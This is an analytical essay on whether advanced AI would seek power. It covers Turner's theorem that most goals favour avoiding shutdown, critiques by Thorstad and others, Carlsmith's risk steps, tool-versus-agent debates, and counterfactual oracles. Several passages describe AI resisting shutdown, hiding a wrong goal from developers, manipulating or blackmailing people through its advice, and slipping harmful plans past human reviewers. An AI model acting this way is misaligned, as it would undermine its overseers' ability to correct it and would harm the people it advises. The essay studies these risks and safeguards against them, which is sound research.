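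Imagine an AI at a fork. One action shuts it down for good. The other leads to a junction, from which it can move to any of three end states and stay there. The AI will spend the rest of time in one of four end states, counting shutdown, and only the value of that end state matters to it. Now draw a value for each end state, independently and from the same continuous distribution. Each has the same chance of being the best, so

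P(shutdown is best) = 1/4

P(avoiding shutdown is best) = 3/4

The AI avoids shutdown in three cases out of four, even though survival has no value of its own under its goal. If 99 end states lay beyond the junction, it would avoid shutdown in 99 cases out of 100.

The argument also works without the random draw. Any four different values, such as 10, 7, 4 and 1, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. Six of these put the highest value on shutdown, and the other 18 put it on a different end state. Turner and colleagues use the same kind of counting for a much larger class of worlds.

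They describe a world as a Markov decision process, which has a finite list of states and actions and a fixed probability of moving from one state to another after each action. A *reward function*, R, gives every state a number. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state, and it is optimal if no other policy earns more reward. The *orbit* of R is the set of reward functions that assign the same numbers to the states in every possible order. For each R′ in the orbit, write A if some optimal policy ends up somewhere other than shutdown, and S if some optimal policy ends in shutdown. Then

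#{R′ in orbit(R) : A and not S} ≥ #{R′ in orbit(R) : S and not A}

where # means "the number of". In words, if every reordering of the rewards had a vote, shutdown could never win. In the small case it loses by three to one.

The result holds for every reward function R, as long as the agent follows a policy that maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future and can reach at least one other state and stay there. With two or more such states, the reverse inequality no longer holds in general. Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man. When a ghost catches the player, the game ends in a single final state, while staying alive keeps thousands of others within reach. Staying alive is therefore optimal under most reorderings of the rewards, even though most of them look nothing like Pac-Man's real scoring.

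The paper also defines the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*(s, γ) is the most reward an agent can collect starting from state s, and E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the present state, which the agent can't change. γ is between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If reward values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and γ is close to 1, shutdown in the small case has a power of about 1/2 and the junction has a power of about 3/4.

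More power in this sense is not always better. Turner and colleagues give an example with three end states, in which one route leads to all three and another leads more directly to two of them. The first route has more power (3/4 compared with 2/3), but it is the best choice only one time in three, because it is slower to reach the two end states that both routes lead to.

### From random goals to trained systems

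Turner and colleagues say they have not proved that superintelligent AI would seek power. Their agents act optimally and know the full state of the world, whereas real agents usually see only part of it and learn policies that are rarely optimal. They still expected their main conclusions to apply to real agents. A chapter of Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones.

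A bigger gap is that the vote counts every reordering equally, but developers do not choose goals at random. Thorstad illustrates this with an old lady who needs help crossing the street. He values helping her at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Of the 24 ways to reorder these values, 18 favour a crime, exactly as in the small case. That does not mean he has a 75% chance of committing one, because his values come from his upbringing and his understanding of right and wrong, not from a random draw. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking.

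Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how the modeller divides up the world. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland had nine of the twelve end states in the small case, the best end state would be in Dreamland in nine cases out of twelve, and most goals would now favour giving up control. Thorstad says that defenders of the theorem must either accept this as an easy fix or admit that counting states is a poor guide to behaviour. The second seems right, because a real AI is unlikely to give up a project just because a modeller has divided the shutdown state into nine. Omohundro's simpler reason still holds: an AI with a goal in the outside world can do little to achieve that goal once it is switched off. This reason applies only to AIs with such goals.

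Avoiding shutdown also falls far short of taking over. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents who care enough about the future will gather resources at other agents' expense, but they have not proved it. They say they do not yet formally understand whether, when or why seeking power leads an agent to disempower others. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people might even reduce an AI's options, since it would have fewer agents to interact with.

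The theorem therefore supports Bostrom's thesis for optimal agents whose goals are chosen at random. To apply it to a trained system, someone must explain why training would give the system a dangerous goal.

### Learning something other than the target

Soares offers such an explanation in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*. His first claim was that long, difficult tasks require an AI to want something in the behaviourist sense. His second is that it need not want what its developers trained it to pursue. Evolution selected early humans for leaving descendants, and an observer might have thought this was their goal. They actually wanted good food, warmth and the admiration of friends, which in their environment usually went along with having descendants. Once people invented birth control, they could pursue these things without having children. Soares expects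 an AI to end up with a similar mix of goals that go along with success in training, though he says he gives even less argument for this claim than for the first.

Researchers have seen small examples. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys but also came to value the keys themselves. In places with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to harvest trees where trees were plentiful, then cut down whole forests in new surroundings. In the tomato experiment the reward itself was wrong, but these agents could learn the wrong lesson even from a correct reward, because the right and wrong lessons worked equally well in training.

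Soares argues that the danger comes from combining the two claims. In his scenario, an AI that is good at overcoming obstacles leaves training with the wrong target, and its developers notice and try to shut it down. Their attempt interferes with the AI's plans, so it becomes another obstacle that the AI is good at overcoming.

Thorstad replies that these examples come from very simple systems. A system that learns from text on nearly every subject meets far more varied situations, so fewer wrong lessons would fit them all. Thorstad adds that any current language model can explain why ignoring the chests would be a mistake. But people who use birth control can also explain what evolution selected for, and knowing this doesn't make them want more children. The point about breadth of training is stronger. Unlike evolution, developers can also examine a system, find that it learned the wrong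 thing and train it again. This helps only if they can recognise the mistake, and an AI with a bad goal might have a reason to hide it.

Thorstad's stronger objection is to the word "slightly" in the danger premise. An AI that placed a little too much value on people drinking green tea would have a slightly wrong goal but would threaten nobody. He describes two kinds of error that could lead to disaster. An AI might put far too little weight on people losing control of their future, or it might weigh that loss reasonably but value something else so much that enough of it outweighs the loss.

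As an invented example of the second error, suppose an AI scores 1 point for each patient it cures and loses 1,000,000 points for seizing control from people. A plan to seize control would then outscore a lawful plan if it cured two million more patients. If the AI could earn at most 500,000 points for cures, no number of cures would outweigh the penalty. So a seemingly small error can be dangerous if it sets no cap on a value that the AI can increase without limit. Errors like the one about green tea are much less worrying, and the danger premise is too broad if it covers them.

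### Ruthless by default

Byrnes thinks outcome search leads to disaster even without an unlucky mistake about keys or chests. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he says the whole purpose of reinforcement learning and planning algorithms is to find actions that maximise an objective by any available means, so they turn harmless-sounding objectives into ruthless ones. "It's good if the human is happy" becomes a drive to make the human's happiness as probable as possible, perhaps by drugging them. "It's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying", because people can only penalise the lies they notice.

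Byrnes cites the experience of people who built such systems before language models came to dominate the field. He says they found that the algorithms, whenever they worked at all, were ruthless unless programmers made a special effort to prevent it. This worries him in AIs that could run companies or invent new sciences on their own for years, but not in systems that play chess or design computer chips.

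Byrnes agrees that today's language models mostly don't behave like this, because they learned mainly by imitating people. In the comments on his essay, he argued that this protection would wear off in an AI that kept learning by itself. He imagined sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world for thousands of years. To develop new sciences, they would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep, and he thinks only testing ideas by their results could keep them on track for that long. Over the centuries, what they learned from results would dilute what they had learned from people.

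One commenter objected that developers could keep training the models in good character throughout. The commenter thought such methods had a better than 50% chance of keeping AIs decent, but was less confident about superintelligence. The arithmetic partly supports the objection. If each century of new learning adds as much training as the original, the original makes up only 5% of the total after 19 centuries. But if a tenth of all new training is about character, character training never falls below a tenth of the total. Nobody knows whether a tenth would be enough, or whether the AI would treat the lessons in character as another test to pass.

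Another commenter noted that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of language model training. If so, the good behaviour of earlier models becomes a less reliable guide to how later ones will behave, even if Byrnes is wrong about what superintelligence requires.

Byrnes thinks human brains run on the same kind of algorithms as the AI he describes, and that social instincts keep most people from being ruthless. He allows that a new technique could do the same for AI. His argument therefore supports the danger premise for present methods, but on his account most people are a counterexample to the idea that every powerful planner must be ruthless.

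### How much power would an AI want?

Even if an AI has some reason to gain power, that reason might be weak. Thorstad separates three claims that writers often treat as one: that power would help an agent achieve its goals, that the agent will therefore pursue power, and that it will pursue enough power to disempower humanity permanently. The argument for catastrophe depends on the third. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

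Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, distinguish two kinds of power and explain how an AI could seek one without the other. The first is having a plan that still works when circumstances change. A traveller who has money for a taxi in case the bus breaks down has more of this power than one who doesn't. Levinstein and Rushing expect any capable agent with a distant goal to seek it. The second is control over resources that matter to humanity, and whether an agent would seek that depends on its goal and abilities. The US president controls enormous resources, but the job wouldn't help someone who wanted to play professional baseball. An AI that wanted 100,000 Twitter followers could take over the world and force people to follow it, or it could learn to write scathing posts.

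They also describe circumstances in which takeover would be more attractive. An AI might see people, or a rival AI that people could build, as a threat to its survival. It might need large amounts of a material that people also need. Or it might kill people as a side effect of something else. But an AI with no body might want to keep people around to trade with.

The argument is also weaker if the AI has a short time horizon. In the small example with four endings, the AI gave weight to the whole future. If γ were 0, it would give weight only to the next state, so it would compare shutdown with the junction. Each would be better half the time, and the three-in-four tendency to avoid shutdown would disappear. A less extreme example is an AI that has to finish a trial report by Friday. It gains nothing from resources that arrive next month and has no reason to resist a shutdown on Saturday,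 though it may still have a reason to resist one on Thursday.

A goal can include respect for norms. The medicine AI from earlier chose the honest plan once its score penalized harm to patients, and a score could also penalize deceiving the regulator or resisting its owners. The AI could still search just as well, but the norm would have to cover what people care about, so that the AI doesn't find a permitted way to do the same harm, and have enough weight in the score when the stakes rise. Neither Bostrom's thesis nor Turner's theorem settles the design question of whether developers can reliably build such an AI.

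### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith's case for danger does not assume that an AI maximises a single score, and it begins with three properties. *Advanced capability* means outperforming the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. *Agentic planning* means using a model of the world to plan how to reach an objective, and then acting on the plan. *Strategic awareness* means that this model is fairly accurate about what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people. Planning and awareness can occur separately, since a chess program plans without strategic awareness, and a system could understand politics perfectly without ever acting on a plan.

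He then breaks the risk into six steps, each of which assumes the ones before it. By 2070:

1. People will be able to build systems with all three properties at a feasible cost.
2. They will have strong incentives to build and use them.
3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to use.
4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in unintended ways, and together they will do more than $1 trillion of damage.
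5. Some of this will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

In April 2021 Carlsmith put the chance of all six steps at about 5%, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. Six steps with a 61% chance each would give 5%, and raising each to 68% would give 10%, so small changes at every step can double the total. Levinstein and Rushing gave a personal estimate of 25% for the narrower question of whether an advanced AI would pursue power in a way that threatened humanity's existence.

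The danger premise corresponds to steps three and four. Carlsmith's version gives developers an easier task than the premise suggests. They have to make sure that an AI doesn't seek power in unintended ways in any situation it meets, but they don't have to give it exactly the right goals. An AI could be wrong about green tea and still meet this requirement. But the third step is also a comparison, so whether it's true depends on what else developers could build and how useful those systems would be.

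## Is an AI that only gives advice safer?

The simplest alternative to a system that plans and acts is a tool AI, which plans but leaves the decision to people. According to *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Karnofsky seems to have introduced the idea in a 2011 discussion with Tallinn. He developed it in his 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute.

### A map program for everything

Karnofsky used Google Maps as his model of an AI that only gives advice. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* records that he thought it was safe because nothing in the program rewards it for influencing the driver. The program might process a request incorrectly and rank the wrong route first, but it isn't designed to trick anyone.

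He wrote the idea out as a short program, which does four things:

1. Work out from the user's request how good each possible outcome would be.
2. For every possible action, predict the outcome from a fixed set of data and score it.
3. Keep the action with the highest score.
4. Report that action, with its predicted effects at different times and under different assumptions.

An agent would carry out the action at step 4. Karnofsky suspected, without being highly confident, that all intelligence involves considering and scoring options before acting. If so, programmers could always leave out the code that acts.

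Some people objected that an AI has to gather data, which is a kind of action. Karnofsky answered that a tool could work with the data it had and recommend what else to collect. People could let it collect some kinds of data on its own once experience showed that this was safe. Others expected a powerful AI to come from a program that rewrites its own code, and thought this would turn it into an agent. He doubted both claims and suggested that people could stop the rewriting after a set number of rounds and still have a tool. He also hoped that a tool would help researchers work out what goals to give an agent and test those goals before any agent acted on them.

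In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that he had once thought the difference between tools and agents might explain why experts weren't worried about AI risk. He had since concluded that no field had the relevant expertise. This changed his view of the experts but doesn't settle whether a tool would be safer.

### What "report" has to mean

Yudkowsky answered the proposal in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He thought Karnofsky's program relied on four abilities nobody knew how to build: understanding what the user wants, predicting what each action would do, finding good plans without checking all of them, and explaining the result.

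Even Google Maps doesn't check every route. It uses shortcuts in its search, so the route it displays depends partly on which routes those shortcuts make easy to find. Rubik's Cube was a much harder problem. Researchers took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. They had to study the structure of the puzzle and invent new software. Yudkowsky concluded that an AI able to outdo them would also have to do original research and write its own code, which would make it very different from a map program.

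Explaining the result is also hard. When a chess computer recommends a pawn move, the full reason for the move is a tree of billions of positions. If an AI supplies a DNA sequence for a protein that it predicts will cure cancer, no person can confirm by reasoning that the protein will fold as predicted. Users who were tired of taking answers on trust might change the AI's scoring to reward plans that people can understand. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter to show how this could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the AI reports that no cure exists and that death is certain and close. The patient believes this and commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the report come true.

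The AI in this story did nothing except answer. Yudkowsky considered other scores and found a problem with each. If the score measures how good the outcome is, a false explanation can score higher than a true one by leading the user to a better result. If it measures the user's happiness, the best report may be one that persuades the user to take drugs. He argued that "just make suggestions" is an English phrase that a programmer has to turn into something exact before anyone can judge its safety, though he didn't say that any of these failures was certain. He also admitted that he had made little progress in specifying precisely what people gain by approving an AI's suggestions.

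One reply is to separate finding a plan from presenting it. A planner would search for the best plan on the assumption that the user follows instructions, so it would gain nothing from misleading anyone. An explainer would then describe the plan, and the explainer's score wouldn't depend on what the user did next. The planner might still choose suicide when asked about the disease, because it is cheap and gets rid of it. But the explainer would state this openly, and the patient would refuse. The separation removes the reason for deceptive wording, but it doesn't help with a plan that looks good and turns out to be harmful.

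### When the plan itself is the danger

In his 2021 discussions with Ngo, Yudkowsky asked why it should matter who carries out a plan. Suppose a superintelligent AI designs a nanomachine. It could send the DNA sequences straight to a laboratory, or a person could retype them into an email. The laboratory would make the same thing either way. Involving a person makes this safer only if that person can tell a safe sequence from a dangerous one.

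*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a partly fictionalised conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth, extends this to plans in general. Most possible plans for curing cancer would fail. Wentworth argues that most of the rest involve gaining power or resources, since these help with anything hard. He also argues that most ways of gaining them would harm people, because human values are complicated and a plan is unlikely to respect them by accident. Since his argument is about the plans rather than an agent, it would apply equally to an oracle that picked one and printed it.

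Suppose the medicine AI considers 10,000 plans. Ten of them would get the medicine approved, but nine of those ten would harm people. If the AI judges plans only by whether they lead to approval, it has no reason to prefer any of the ten, so it picks a harmful one 90% of the time.

Now add a reviewer who catches 99% of harmful plans and approves every harmless one. Over 1,000 requests, the AI proposes about 900 harmful plans and 100 harmless ones. The reviewer approves 9 of the harmful plans and all 100 of the others, so the harmful share of approved plans is

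9 / (9 + 100) ≈ 0.083

or about 8%. That is a great improvement on 90%, but a company that approved twelve plans this way should expect one of them to harm people. The reviewer would also have to read about nine plans for each one she approved.

A harder search makes matters worse. Suppose the AI considers a hundred times as many plans and finds 900 harmful ones that work, along with 100 harmless ones. If each harmful plan has a 1% chance of fooling the reviewer, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of them would fool her is

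1 − 0.99^900 ≈ 0.9999

With only nine harmful plans, it was less than 9%. One harmful plan that the reviewer would approve is enough to cause harm if the AI recommends the highest-scoring plan that it expects her to approve. In the earlier medicine example, hiding the bad reactions scored higher than the honest plan. The reviewer is as careful as before, but the search now finds the mistakes she would make. An AI that searches for ways to get the medicine approved would also have to predict whether she would approve each plan, because a rejected plan can't get the medicine approved.

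The company could instead pick at random from the plans she would approve. This would keep the risk at about 8%, but the company would get an average plan rather than the best one. The company could also train the AI to suggest only plans that seem reasonable. The narrator of the Wentworth conversation can't tell whether this would make the problem better or worse, because the AI might learn to produce harmful plans that seem reasonable.

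### How many working plans are harmful?

The figure of nine harmful plans to one harmless plan is invented, and Wentworth gives no way to estimate the real one. In the comments on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, Ngo objected that the argument has the same form for every task, including tasks where it clearly fails. He replaced "cure cancer" with other goals, including beating a chess grandmaster, proving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company, and taking over the galaxy. The argument fails for chess, and he guessed that it also fails for the Riemann hypothesis. He was willing to accept it for taking over the galaxy, but he saw nothing in it to show whether it holds for curing cancer.

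One commenter proposed that the danger depends on how hard a task is and how much it involves the real world. Proving the Riemann hypothesis and founding a large company are both hard, but the proof involves only mathematics, while the company involves other people at every step. Ngo asked why the danger should begin at that level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level.

Another commenter thought that even chess could be dangerous if the question were broad enough. An oracle asked for the plan most likely to beat a grandmaster might tell the player to ask about the grandmaster's trip to Madrid. The grandmaster had an affair there, so he realises that someone knows and loses on purpose. The player has delivered a blackmail threat without knowing it, and a reviewer reading the plan would have seen only small talk. Ngo agreed that a system willing to do such things would win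 more reliably. But a system can play very well without them, so he didn't think that training an AI to win would necessarily produce one that blackmails people.

The 90% is also doubtful because an AI doesn't draw its plans evenly from everything that would work, just as developers don't choose an AI's goals at random. A model that learned from human writing will tend to suggest what people would suggest. This could make harmful plans rare for familiar problems, but it helps less with problems that people have never solved, because the model has no human solutions to copy.

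### What else can people do besides approve or reject?

People can ask the AI for reasons. Karnofsky's tool would list the likely effects of each step and the next-best actions. If a plan for the medicine trial left some patients out of the analysis, the company could ask why, and how including them would change the odds of approval. Reasons help most when a step is easier to check than it was to find. Mathematics is the best case, because a computer can check a proof that nobody understands. Proteins are also fairly easy to check. The company can't work out how a new protein will fold, but it can make some and test it on cells before giving it to a patient. The only full test of a ten-year business strategy is to carry it out.

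People can also ask narrower questions. A drug company could ask "How many patients does this trial need?", which keeps the AI's search within statistics, instead of "How do we get this medicine approved?", which widens the search to patients, regulators and whoever reads the answer. The company then has to do the wider search itself, so this works best when its staff know what to ask next.

The AI could also offer several plans and let people choose. In an example from *Tools versus agents*, an AI asked to prevent human suffering comes up with two plans: kill all humans, or cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. That choice is easy, but real options would be harder to tell apart, and options from the same search may share a flaw. If the medicine company asked for three of the ten working plans, all three would be harmful 70% of the time.

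These measures make disaster harder, though they don't guarantee safety. To succeed, a harmful plan would have to be so complicated that the people carrying it out never noticed where it was leading. An AI that only gives advice should therefore be safer than an equally capable agent until it can produce such plans. Yudkowsky doubts that this advantage helps much, because he thinks any plan powerful enough to save the world would already be too complicated for people to check. His doubt matters less for people who want help with ordinary medicine trials.

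### Would the best plan be to build an agent?

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Tools want to become agents* that a tool AI, which only gives advice, might lead people, through its advice, to let it act. Suppose someone asks the tool for the best way to reach a goal with the resources available. The tool is one of those resources, and perhaps the most powerful. For almost any goal, the best plan may therefore be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal, and the plan gets better as the tool gets smarter.

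The company could refuse a plan in which this was explicit. But Armstrong pointed out that a complicated plan might do it as a side effect, for example by copying the tool's software into another system. A plan might also lead people to consult the tool often and always follow its advice, which would make the tool an agent in practice, acting through them.

Commenters disputed how far this applies to real software. One said a tool does nothing by default, so a person who tells it to do a finite task and stop has nothing to fear. Armstrong replied that a tool could suggest a plan and stop, but the plan could still be to turn the tool into an agent. The commenter answered that Google Maps doesn't give directions to Timbuktu when someone asks the way to Tunbridge Wells. Another commenter thought future tools would descend from tools that had never become agents, and wanted Armstrong to define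 when a tool becomes an agent. Armstrong said he could easily construct a toy case in which the tool's top plan was to become an agent, but he accepted that the real question was how well this applied to realistic cases.

The answer depends largely on which plans the tool can consider. If it only compares trial designs, "make me an agent" isn't among its options. If it accepts any request and can propose anything that people or computers can do, that option is available, and for long projects with many setbacks it may well be the best one. A company might also take the same path without being told to. One commenter asked how anyone would stop people from making a tool more like an agent when each small step seemed like a good idea at the time. (Whether competition would push them to do it is a separate question.)

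### Answers that can't make themselves come true

Armstrong also worked on oracles that would have no reason to manipulate anyone. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) deliberately assumes a worst case, in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and would get the highest possible reward by escaping human control. It also assumes that the oracle could say at least one thing that would persuade people to let it out, which an ordinary oracle would then say.

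They propose a *counterfactual oracle*, which earns reward only when nobody reads its answer. Most of the time, the system gives the oracle no reward, shuts it down, and then shows people the answer. Occasionally, at random, it hides the answer from everyone. An automatic process waits to see what happens in the world and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The oracle doesn't know in advance which case it is in. Its reward is

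reward = I × −(F − o)²

where o is its answer, F is the true value, and I is 1 if the system hides the answer and 0 if people read it. Persuading someone to let it out earns nothing, because it gets no reward when anyone is reading. Its best strategy is to answer with the value it expects F to have if nobody sees the answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the public heard a prediction, it affected the company's profit:

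profit = 0.7 × (profit with no prediction) + 0.6 × (predicted profit)

Suppose a company would make 6 if the oracle gave no prediction. A counterfactual oracle predicts 6, and the company makes 7.8 once the public hears this. An oracle rewarded for accurate public predictions could predict 10.5. The company would then make 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5, so the prediction would be exactly right, but only because publishing it changed how much the company made. In the experiment, the network's error fell to zero on hidden answers but not on public ones, as intended.

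An oracle that ignores its own influence is well suited to giving warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that someone who asks about future dangers wants a prediction that people will then prove wrong by acting on it. It also describes a version in which answers are hidden only in the imagined world that the AI uses for planning. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) uses a diagram to trace the causes of the oracle's reward. Real-world events don't affect that reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence them.

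The design restricts what people can ask. If they ask whether a treatment will work, someone has to test the treatment even when the answer is hidden, or the system can't score the answer. When an answer is hidden, people must not put the same question to a second oracle, because the first might predict this and base its answer on a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer. Asking for plans is harder still, because someone or something would have to carry out an original plan for the system to score it by its results. The oracle could then affect the world through the plan even though nobody had read it.

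Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a *low-bandwidth oracle*, which can only choose from a short list of answers that people consider safe, such as "yes" and "no". People read all its answers, so it suits questions whose best answer doesn't change once people hear it. For example, to find the most promising research project, people could fund the oracle's choice and another picked at random, then reward the oracle for how much better its choice did.

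Combining short answers into a long one can bring the danger back. Suppose people are sure that messages are safe only up to five bits, but a question has 1,024 possible answers, so answering it takes ten. Two oracles could each supply half of the answer, but they could also each supply half of a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider this safe only if people can check and reward the first half before asking for the second. Anyone who tried to get a full plan for the medicine trial one short answer at a time would face the same difficulty.

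Oracles like these are therefore useful for forecasting and for choosing from a known list. They help much less with the tasks that best support the usefulness premise, where nobody can list the possible answers in advance. Bengio's Scientist AI is another attempt to get predictions without manipulation, by changing how the AI learns.

### People can supply the agency

The discussion so far has assumed that the people asking for advice want a good result. In Carlsmith's argument, the danger also comes from the AI itself, which must combine advanced capability with planning and an understanding of power. But a person can supply the planning and understanding, so that the AI needs only the capability. A catastrophe could then happen even if the AI pursued no goals of its own.

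For example, a state intelligence agency might have an AI that is extraordinarily good at hacking and persuasion but never acts unless someone gives it a task. Its officers use it to gain power. They choose the targets, judge when to hide, and plan how to respond to resistance. At each stage they ask the AI what to do next and follow its advice. If they succeeded, nearly everyone else could permanently lose control over the future. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, shows the same division of work on a small scale, since the worm had no aims of its own and carried out an attack that people had spent years planning.

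This is misuse, so it doesn't support the inseparability premise, but it does count against tool AI as a complete answer to catastrophic risk. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes the same point about oracles: people can misuse even a safely confined one. Unlike a nuclear weapon, an AI could also help with many kinds of attack at once, and its owners could copy it at almost no cost.

The danger of people using AI to seek power might arrive sooner than an AI that seeks power by itself, because it requires less of the AI. It might also be easier to stop. One person can direct only so many systems, and a group of conspirators has to send messages and move money, which investigators can detect. Governments already have police, courts and access controls for dealing with dangerous people, but these would not catch an honest company whose managers had stopped reading the AI's plans before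 approving them.

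## Would AI that acts on its own displace AI that only advises?

An honest company might stop reading its AI's plans because reading them takes time and its competitors have stopped. In the competitive version of the argument, that pressure is enough for agents to take customers from Karnofsky's tool AI, even if the tool works exactly as he hoped. Gwern Branwen made this case in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a 2016 essay he has since updated. He makes two claims, either of which could be true without the other. His economic claim is that agents are worth more because they act. His intelligence claim is that agents also become better at thinking, because they can choose their own data, computation and experiments.

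### What approval costs

The economic claim starts from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. Speeding up one part of a process helps less and less, because the parts that stay slow take up more and more of the total. If people account for a share h of the time a job takes, and everything else becomes s times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

If people account for half the time a job takes, h is 0.5, and even an infinitely fast AI can only double the job's speed. Branwen gives the example of a high-frequency trading program that has to wait for a human.

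Suppose an AI needs 200 actions to finish a job, at five seconds each. Working alone, it takes about 17 minutes. If a person spends one minute approving each action, the job takes about 3 hours 37 minutes, thirteen times as long. Now suppose a new model acts ten times as fast. Alone, it finishes in under two minutes. With approvals, it still takes about 3 hours 22 minutes, 121 times as long. An employer therefore has much more to gain by removing the reviewer when the AI is faster.

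The penalty shrinks if she approves only the actions that matter. If one action in 20, such as a payment or a letter to the regulator, needs her approval, the original job takes about 27 minutes. But someone has to pick out those actions, and that can be hard. For example, leaving a few patients out of an analysis may look like routine data cleaning.

Approval also adds little delay, relative to the whole job, when most of the time goes to something other than the AI's work or the reviewer's. A drug trial takes years largely because patients take years to get better or worse. Two hundred one-hour approvals would add about five working weeks, even if all other work stopped during each one. So the economic claim is strong for trading and writing software, but much weaker for work that has to wait for physical processes.

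A human reviewer can make the work worse as well as slower. Branwen describes "advanced chess", in which people and chess programs play as teams. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the people mostly picked among moves the program suggested. By around 2007, human mistakes were increasingly deciding games, and some were as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. The comparison with medicine is imperfect, because the person and the program had the same goal, checkmate, so the person had only skill to contribute. A reviewer at the drug company also contributes a judgment about what the company should be trying to do, and that judgment is still needed when the AI is more skilful.

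In Branwen's military example, from the same period, the US Air Force was struggling to hire enough pilots to oversee its drones. He thought this was slowly reducing human control to a formality. He notes that by 2019, Pentagon papers were discussing autonomous weapons whose actions people would audit only afterwards.

Speed has its own risks. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in under an hour. Branwen was not surprised, since no firm in that business could stay profitable with many people in the loop. A company has a reason to add checks when it loses its own money this way, but less reason when the losses fall on others.

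Branwen also argues that people want results and treat advice as a substitute. A driver using Google Maps wants to be at the destination and would rather not drive at all. YouTube benefited from pursuing results directly. Its recommendation system used to predict which video a user would watch next, but YouTube switched to a reinforcement learning method that took account of the later effects of each recommendation. In a 2019 talk, the lead developer called this the site's biggest improvement from a single launch in two years and said it could "lead the users toward a different state". Although the system only recommends videos, it shows both the usefulness and the danger of outcome search.

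Buyers can want a result without wanting an AI that has aims of its own. Spreadsheets and word processors do nothing until someone uses them, and no program that acts on its own has replaced them. A firm that buys trading software wants it to trade without waiting for permission, but wants the profits for itself. The market rewards action on the buyer's behalf, which is narrower than the pursuit of independent aims that the danger premise is about.

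### Choosing what to learn from

The intelligence claim is the more surprising one, because it implies that an agent would be better than a tool even at giving advice. Branwen first proves that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose only to answer, as a tool does. This assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. To show that the agent would be better, he describes the choices a learning system can make at several levels.

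A neural network can select, within a single computation, which parts of its input to weight most heavily (a technique called attention) and how long to run on a hard case. During training, it can select which examples to train on. A program can also search for better network designs and settings. In 2016 these were separate lines of research, and Branwen listed dozens of papers on them. Attention has since become the basis of the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

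But a model that attends to the important clause in a contract isn't an agent in the sense used so far, because it isn't choosing actions over many steps in pursuit of a goal. If every internal choice counts as agency, then today's tools are already partly agents, and the claim that agents beat tools has much less to do with danger. The evidence about attention shows that flexible computation helps, but not that a good adviser must be able to act on the world.

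Choosing data and experiments is a stronger example. Suppose a medicine works above some unknown dose, and there are 1,000 possible doses to consider. A researcher who tests the middle dose learns which half contains the threshold, then tests the middle of that half, and so on. Since 2^10 = 1,024, ten tests are enough. Someone testing doses at random would need on the order of 1,000 tests to be as precise. In general, for an error of ε, the number of tests grows like

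1/ε with random tests

log(1/ε) with chosen tests

Real trials are noisier than this, so the gain is smaller, but the reason for it is general. Most random data repeats what a learner already knows, so a learner can gain by choosing tests that target what it doesn't know.

A dataset may also leave out the cases that matter most. Branwen imagines training a robot arm on random movements. Almost none of them would end with the arm gripping anything, so the data would contain almost no successes. To learn to grip, the arm has to try its best guess, observe the result and try again. Data from experts can also be incomplete, because experts avoid the worst mistakes and a model trained on their work has no examples of what follows from one. A tool trained this way may be safe in that it takes no action, yet give terrible advice as soon as something unusual happens.

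His best-known example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. It first learned to predict the moves in human games, which is how a tool would learn. It then improved from professional level to well beyond any human by playing against itself.

A tool could get much of the benefit of chosen experiments without acting freely. A researcher could approve and run each test it recommends, which would be feasible for the drug company's ten doses, or it could practise where its actions affect nobody, as AlphaGo did on a simulated board. This works when useful experiments are few or a simulation is accurate, but not when learning takes millions of trials in a world that nobody can simulate, which might be true of learning to run a company.

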